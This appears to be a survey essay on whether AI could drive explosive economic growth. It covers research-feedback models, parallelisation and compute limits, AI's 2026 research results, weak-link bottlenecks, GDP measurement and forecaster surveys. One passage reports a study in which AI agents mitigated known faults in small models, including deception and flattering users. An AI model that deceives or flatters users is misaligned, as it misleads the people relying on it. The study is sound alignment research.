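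Both results also assume that enough automated work can always make up for slow progress in human work. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks in human tasks matter, but show that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to show dramatic growth. The six-year simulation is best read as an example of how strong the feedback could be, because AI need not automate software research completely while doing so little elsewhere.

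### Limits to working in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticises the usual models, in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, hiring a million engineers would not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

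The parameter λ already allows for some duplication. When λ is 0.75, ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 32,000 times as fast. Trammell proposes that people's or machines' tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results limit how much effort they can use at once. Beyond that limit, extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

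If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result, an explosion in growth, still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. They can all start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records of experiments. But copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

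Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is likely, and this objection doesn't rule out an explosion. But it weakens estimates that rely on past growth, when the number of researchers rose by a few percent a year, or roughly doubled each year in AI laboratories. Those records can't show what would happen if the number rose a thousandfold in a year. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when the extra agents stop helping.

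### Cheaper researchers and abler ones

The simple software model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates efficiency, how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do.

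An explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI only became more efficient, people would still have to do the tasks it couldn't, and those would slow down the rest. If it only became more capable, a fixed stock of computers would be spread over more tasks without doing more work in total.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Growth accelerates only if both

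λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Research never has to become fully automated, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates μ from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, of the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The time a skilled person would need for these tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Only some of this progress counts, because more than half of it came from extra computing power rather than better software.

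The resulting ratios are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed one, but the uncertainty range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, 49 percent of the combinations produced an explosion. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the combinations, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty.

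The capability ratio may be less reliable than it looks. It is based on 96 tasks and assumes that AI can do any research task that takes people less than a certain time. Choosing a promising research direction might take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also counts only the computers that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments.

### Scarce computers and slow experiments

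Experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other preliminary work, and the rest on training the final versions of its models. If every new idea needed a large experiment, adding AI researchers without adding computers would mostly make them wait longer to run their experiments.

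Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The question matters because the software loop is unusual mainly in needing no new hardware. If it needed more chips, progress would depend on how quickly people could build them. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so even a loop that needed chips could be fast while that growth lasted.

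Some improved methods are also useful only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which AI capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, even excellent new methods discovered by AI would not raise capability until T increased.

Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI improved that part until it needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double. Data could be another constraint. Cleaning up existing text may bring a one-off gain, while AI might help produce new training exercises for much longer.

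Another limit, which Ord emphasises, is the minimum time each turn of the feedback loop takes. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double computing speeds in two years, then work twice as fast and double them again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Speeds would become infinite after four years. But if each new generation of computers took at least six months to build, speeds would double only four times in those four years, a 16-fold gain.

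Ord therefore expects any intelligence explosion to be superexponential for a while without heading towards infinity. His reasoning counts against models that predict a date for a singularity, but much less against very fast progress.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's feedback on its own development is still too weak to sustain acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many tests. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, which they put at 1; the gain in research productivity per index point; and the number of points gained per log unit of improvement in software efficiency, which is about 6.5. Acceleration can sustain itself if the product exceeds one, which requires each point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

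The best available evidence suggests that each additional point raises productivity by about 9 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

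That fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and programming productivity isn't the same as overall research productivity. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

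Their result is compatible with Tadepalli's. They estimate the strength of a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually become self-sustaining if recent trends continued. The loop could be weak today and still become strong later, provided AI keeps taking over research tasks.

### What AI achieved in research in 2026

Machines can now produce important new results, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which AI solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Later that month it released a computer-checked proof, also by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five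 outside experts accepted the proof in November, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a proof written in the right form. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That success rate is excellent when failed attempts are cheap and easy to discard, but it would be much less useful in drug trials, where each attempt can cost millions and take years.

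AI also does well at improving AI when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified the faults and chosen how to measure them, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether AI can find the right problem to work on.

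Judging research proposals is harder for AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a later test in which two newer models scored near chance and one did worse.

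With only 92 pairs, random variation can move a score by about 10 points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between AI and people is less likely to be due to chance. But the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Choosing the next step may be easier than judging a whole proposal. Together, the two results suggest that AI's research judgement is uneven, so its success at proving theorems is a poor guide to how well it would direct a laboratory.

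AI could also change which questions people study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of natural science papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. There is also evidence that AI can broaden research. After AlphaFold2, an AI system, predicted the structures of many proteins, scientists did more basic research on proteins whose structures had previously been unknown.

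Competition could push firms towards smaller advances even if AI were good at finding radical ones. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI at first makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields. Once it has automated enough research, rivals overtake each new product so quickly that risky projects are no longer profitable, and firms turn to incremental work. Knowledge can still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, but in some versions of the model its growth eventually slows.

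AI's strongest results so far are in mathematics and programming, where it can test many attempts cheaply. Much of the work in the software loop also allows such testing, so AI development could speed up well before research in medicine, energy or manufacturing does. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could spread if better software also made AI good at learning from a few expensive experiments, but research from 2026 offers little evidence of that yet.

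## Tasks, resources and institutions that could hold growth back

AI is speeding up mathematics and programming before medicine, construction or care work, so its effect on total growth depends on how much the slow activities hold back the fast ones. Essential tasks that are slow to improve are called weak links. They could keep growth close to 2 percent even if machines became enormously better at most work.

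### What it would be worth to make tasks free

Suppose machines made some tasks completely free, and let s be those tasks' share of all costs today. If nothing else changed, output would become

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

times as large, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below one.

The formula is easiest to check when σ is 0.5. Output Y then depends on the amounts of the different tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, through

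1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …,

where the a's are constants. Each term's share of the right-hand side is also that task's share of costs. If a task becomes free, people can have an unlimited amount of it and its term vanishes. The right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, so output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output at σ = 0.3 (today = 1) | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
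|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Most of the gain in output comes from the last tasks to become free. At a σ of 0.5, making the tasks that account for the first 90 percent of costs free raises output to 10 times today's level, and doing the same for the next 9 percentage points raises it to 100 times.

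Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They calculate that unlimited free software would make the United States at most about 2 percent richer, because software accounts for about 2 percent of its output. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. If machines did all of it for free, output would rise by less than a fifth at a σ of 0.3.

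That last figure is low partly because the formula assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half. Jones and Tonetti allow for such moves in their full model.

Computers provide some evidence that σ is below one. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. Computing got cheaper faster than people found uses for it. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows how much the results depend on this choice. All the studies describe machines that could do only part of what people do.

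Falling prices also shift spending towards whatever improves slowly, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Suppose an economy spends equally on two tasks, productivity in one rises by 10 percent a year, and productivity in the other never changes. Growth starts at about 5 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move freely between them, growth falls to about 2.4 percent after 24 years and 0.9 percent after 48, because a growing share of spending goes to the task that doesn't improve.

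### Automation since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines as soon as they are cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Total factor productivity therefore grows at

baseline growth + (capital's share of income × m),

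where m is how much faster machines improve than people. The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything unrelated to machines. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1 percent a year and an m of at least 3.6 points. With capital earning 35 percent of income, that gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which is how fast productivity actually grew.

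They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Machine work would have become so abundant that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. If automation had stopped in 1987, car makers would have lost 57 percent of their later productivity growth, retailers and software publishers 50 percent each, and computer makers 20 percent.

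No official statistics record which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which implies that each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

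The results depend heavily on that rate. If the true rate was half that, the lower limit on m drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for nearly all productivity growth. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the "weak link" in their results. That draft attributed essentially all growth since 1950 to automation, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts the share at around half. The 87 percent also falls to 57 if σ is 0.1. The study makes a good case that growth required machines to keep taking over new tasks, but the exact percentage is provisional.

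### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function in which machines can also take over research tasks. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the model once with machines improving as fast as they have in American business as a whole, and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry, where m is 9.5 points.

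| | Machines improve as in business as a whole | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | over 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not before 2100 | around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower simulation, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent a year. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. The two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from this century's data which one the economy was on.

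The slower simulation is also closer to explosive growth than it appears from the 2.5 percent figure. In the version where the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. With Φ at 0.90 it would reach only 9 percent, and with Φ above 1 growth would explode. Past automation therefore supports forecasting slow change over several generations, but not permanently slow growth.

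The faster simulation doesn't describe the present economy. It starts with growth of 4.2 percent, while the American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The simulation's numbers are also still changing. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 put its growth in 2040 at 13 percent.

### Whether automation could outrun the weak links

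In the same model, if capital's share of income stays constant, income per person grows at roughly

baseline growth + q/(1 − σ),

where q is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With q at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is about 2.3 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent would need a q of about 7 percent, and growth of 30 percent would need about 21. In the computer industry, where automation was fastest, q was 4.2 percent. Weak links therefore raise the speed of automation that fast growth requires, but they set no fixed limit on growth as long as machines keep taking over what is left.

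In a reply to the January draft, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) gives several reasons why automation could speed up. He points out that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas firms gain most from improving the tasks that hold them back. The model also treats all ideas as one stock, so it can't represent AI improving itself faster than other technology improves. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise the returns to research. And on some bottleneck tasks, people and machines may work together instead of one replacing the other.

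A model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, supports the first objection. In the model, AI learns to do a task from the data people produce by doing it. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more activity shifts to those that still need people, which generates the data for automating them. Bottlenecks protect wages for a while but also increase the reward for removing them.

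Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that people can increase by investing. In Jones and Tonetti's terms these are machines, so adding them changes little unless they can suddenly do many of the remaining tasks. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

A broader objection is that the historical data come from specialised machines that could each do only a few tasks, so engineers had to automate the next task almost from scratch. A robot that could learn most ordinary jobs would remove many weak links at once, and σ would hardly matter once the remaining bottlenecks were no longer human. Someone who expects such robots by about 2030 can accept the whole model and still predict growth of 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether this has begun.

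Some people expect humans to keep certain jobs for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Much of the disagreement about growth is about whether machines will learn such work in five years or fifty. Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), doubts that AI's success in mathematics and coding will quickly carry over to other work. Hanson thinks clever people mostly have brains that are better at learning many separate skills, rather than a few general tricks that an AI could learn once and use everywhere.

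### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect also starts from tasks, but it needs only one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by importance, and cut their cost by about 15 percent. That implies a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year from a similar calculation.

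The method works for small changes, but it can't capture a sharp change in the growth rate. Even if AI did that 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, the gain could not exceed about 5 percent. The estimates of cost savings come from experiments with early chatbots, so they leave out anything better AI might do. The formula is also a linear approximation. If 90 percent of costs disappeared, it would give a gain of 90 percent, whereas output would rise tenfold at a σ of 0.5. And it includes no feedback from automation to research or investment, so it can only produce a one-time rise in the level of output.

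Other assumptions can make a task-based model produce much faster growth. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* (2026) describes a model of the whole American economy built by Anthropic's economists. In its scenarios, output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI if AI resembles the internet, and 8.3 percent higher if AI can do half of all knowledge work. Output is 32.4 percent higher, with growth reaching 15 percent a year, if AI does nearly all knowledge work and firms adopt it very quickly. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from the assumptions about AI's ability and adoption.

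### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI to keep getting dramatically better but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. But they argue that this would happen in practice only if five conditions all held:

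- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People go on spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on things that still need people or scarce materials.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels of income before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30, which is more extraordinary than the annual rate sounds.

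The conditions are linked, because AI good enough to automate most work would probably also be good at research and at defending computers. Not all of them are strictly necessary. With present technology, a fully automated economy could grow by about 10 percent a year if people saved a quarter of output, and faster if they saved more. Explosive technological progress would add to that growth but isn't required for it. But automating the economy within 10 to 15 years would probably require AI's help with research.

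### Slow organisations and slow rules

Firms have adopted AI quickly but have not yet gained much from it. According to Markus' Academy (2026), about 70 percent of firms use AI, but 6,000 executives surveyed by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas notes that individual studies do find gains, some of more than 50 percent, but these gains had not clearly shown up in national productivity figures at the time of the review.

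Chip design shows why a large gain on one task may do little for the whole product. AI can now arrange a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. But Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that the stages before and after this one, including manufacturing and reliability tests, still hold designers back.

Software companies provide a more direct test. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many firms, yet they release new software only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough. This evidence covers one industry over about a year, and companies may not have reorganised around the new tools yet.

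In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani extend this to the whole economy. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital has to change who does what and who is responsible for mistakes before a better diagnosis helps many patients. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

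Company records also suggest that AI is less capable than forecasters expected. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff used AI between June and October 2026. The length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. Real work was messier than the tests behind those forecasts. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish a trend, but they come from real work at a firm with strong reasons to automate.

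*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid AI progress, rejects the comparison with older technologies and disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but sufficiently capable AI could reorganise a firm or start a rival without the old firm's habits. This would speed adoption much less where the law requires human involvement or a waiting period.

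Clinical trials are the usual example of a task that could hold growth back. Even if AI designs a drug in a day, testing it on people takes years, partly because of regulation and partly because some side effects are slow to appear. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but want researchers to ask how much of the delay could be avoided, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Self-driving cars face resistance in some places even though they are safer than human drivers, and some rules bar AI from giving legal advice.

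Demand for very valuable inventions could put pressure on governments to relax such rules. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* recalls a prediction that patients who wanted AI-designed cures for obesity would force American drug regulators to change quickly. Public demand could plausibly have that effect for a popular medicine, but it is less likely to for a power line across somebody's farm. Slow regulation would hold back world growth only if it were slow nearly everywhere, because a country that allowed faster automation could pull ahead.

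### Human service, land and energy

People may keep paying for human work even after machines can do it. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person was involved. Live music, teaching and care are likely examples. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people could spend more of their income on each other's time, which no one can mass-produce.

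Suppose the output of machine-made goods grows by 30 percent a year and the output of human services doesn't grow at all. Total output then grows by 10 percent if machine-made goods account for a third of spending, but by only 3 percent if they account for a tenth. Growth figures could therefore be fairly ordinary even if everything except human services were fully automated.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that people serving one another could be a large part of such an economy. Investment supports his doubt, because if owners reinvested half of all output in factories and computers, human services could make up at most half of spending, however much people enjoyed them. These services would hold growth back most in a society that preferred consuming to building more machines.

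Natural resources could be weak links too. If land, minerals and energy accounted for 5 percent of costs, their supply never grew and everything else became free, output could rise at most 20-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3. Output growing at 30 percent a year would reach the first limit in about a decade and the second in about five years, but growth would slow before output reached either one.

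The supply of energy and most materials can grow, however. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, so energy use could grow by 30 percent a year for about three decades before reaching that limit. People can also mine poorer ores and recycle metals if energy is cheap. Power stations, mines and grids take years to build, but this is more likely to slow growth at first than to limit it permanently. People can't make more land in the places where they most want to live, so if machines made everything else cheap, much of the extra income could end up as higher rents.

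### Buyers, investors and attackers

An economy can produce only what somebody buys, but in the long run the buyers don't need to earn wages. All income from production goes to somebody, so if wages fell, profits would rise, and shareholders could spend the money or invest it in more machines. Governments could also tax it and pay it out. Haver Analytics argues that AI must create many jobs, because workers need wages before they can consume more. That isn't true in the long run, but a sudden fall in wages could cause a recession if workers cut their spending before owners increased theirs.

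The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. They calculate that the spending is consistent with a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That estimate reflects the firms' bet on a boom, which could be wrong. Hanson thinks that customers pay far too little to justify the spending and that a crash could lead to big cuts in AI development.

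Cyber attacks are the least convincing of the five obstacles if they only destroy output. To cut growth from 30 percent to 10 percent, attackers would have to permanently destroy about 15 percent of output every year. They could do more damage by making people afraid to connect AI to banks, hospitals and power grids. Jones points out that weak links increase the danger, because breaking one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. The harm from AI could then come well before most of the economic gains.

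### What GDP could miss

Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so an enormous technological change could happen without measured growth ever becoming explosive. Suppose the quantity of AI services doubles every year while their price halves, so spending on them stays at 2 percent of the economy. After ten years people use about a thousand times as much AI, but it has added only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. Jones and Tonetti would say this growth figure is roughly right, because a thousand times as much of one thing is worth little when other things remain scarce.

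GDP can also miss benefits. If someone replaces a $300 accountant with a $20 AI service, statisticians could count this as the same service at a lower price, leaving real output unchanged. If they treat the two as different products, recorded output falls even though the customer is better off. A cheap pill that cured a disease could similarly reduce spending on hospitals, and the years of healthy life it added wouldn't count as output.

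Company accounts cause a different error. When a firm builds a data centre, GDP immediately includes the cost as investment. But firms often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense, so GDP can leave out the model itself, although it may be useful for years. An article in the IMF's magazine (2026) concludes that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution and understates its wider effect. Something similar happened with computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow said they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

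Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI's benefits are beginning to appear. He estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He cautions that several more periods of strong growth are needed to confirm a trend.

Measurement error can hide part of a change, but it is a poor excuse for a failed forecast. Someone who predicts a transformation that GDP would not capture should be able to name other figures that would show it, such as electricity generation, the number of working robots or deaths from cancer.

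## What forecasters expect, and why they do not converge

People who know the same arguments about feedback loops and bottlenecks still make very different forecasts. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Surveys and bets show who holds which view and how firmly, but not which forecasts are right.

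### Growth to 2100

Economists first surveyed each other about growth to 2100 mainly because climate models needed the figures. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical method designed for long-run trends. Its main estimate was that world income per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a 90 percent chance that growth will average between 0.3 and 3.9 percent a year. At those rates, average income in 2100 would be between 1.3 and 31 times its 2010 level.

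That range is wider than climate researchers had assumed, but it almost excludes explosive growth. Eighty years of growth at 2 percent followed by ten years at 30 percent would average 4.8 percent, and under the same normal distribution, the chance of an average that high is less than 1 percent.

Later work hasn't moved the consensus towards faster growth. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, asked ten growth specialists about incomes as far ahead as 2300, again for use in climate models. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) reviews existing projections and finds general agreement that growth in world income per person will keep slowing in the coming decades.

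### A tournament that ended further apart

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent.

The economist Matt Clancy describes what happened next in Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Participants read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent. The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI spend 20 to 80 hours each, over two months, learning to summarise the other side's case in a way that side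 accepted. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

Neither group's record settles the matter. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI progress on the first questions to come due, the superforecasters by more. Technologists, however, have overestimated growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued around 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, but growth from 2002 to 2024 was usually well below that, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. Both errors are consistent with AI improving faster than expected and the economy responding less than expected, though that pattern may not last.

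### What people expect if AI progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about economics. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario also requires AI to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

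On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The table shows the median forecasts for annual US GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
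| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

Even 2.5 percent is fairly optimistic compared with the two official long-run projections that Karger and colleagues cite, 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Surprisingly, the last column shows that if machines surpass people at most work by 2030, the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5 percent nearly two decades later. By the earlier calculations, a fully automated economy could grow by about 10 percent a year with present technology and ordinary saving.

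The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s, unless people also keep doing many essential tasks or AI takes as long to spread as electricity did.

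Forecasters were also much more uncertain than the medians show. With rapid progress, the median economist's range for annual growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, with a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. One participating superforecaster, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, forecast 32 percent a year. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

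They also found that most of the disagreement about the long run remained when everyone assumed the same AI progress. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's argument that people mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. But the scenarios specify AI progress only up to 2030, so two people who accept the rapid scenario can still expect very different AI in 2045. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about AI.

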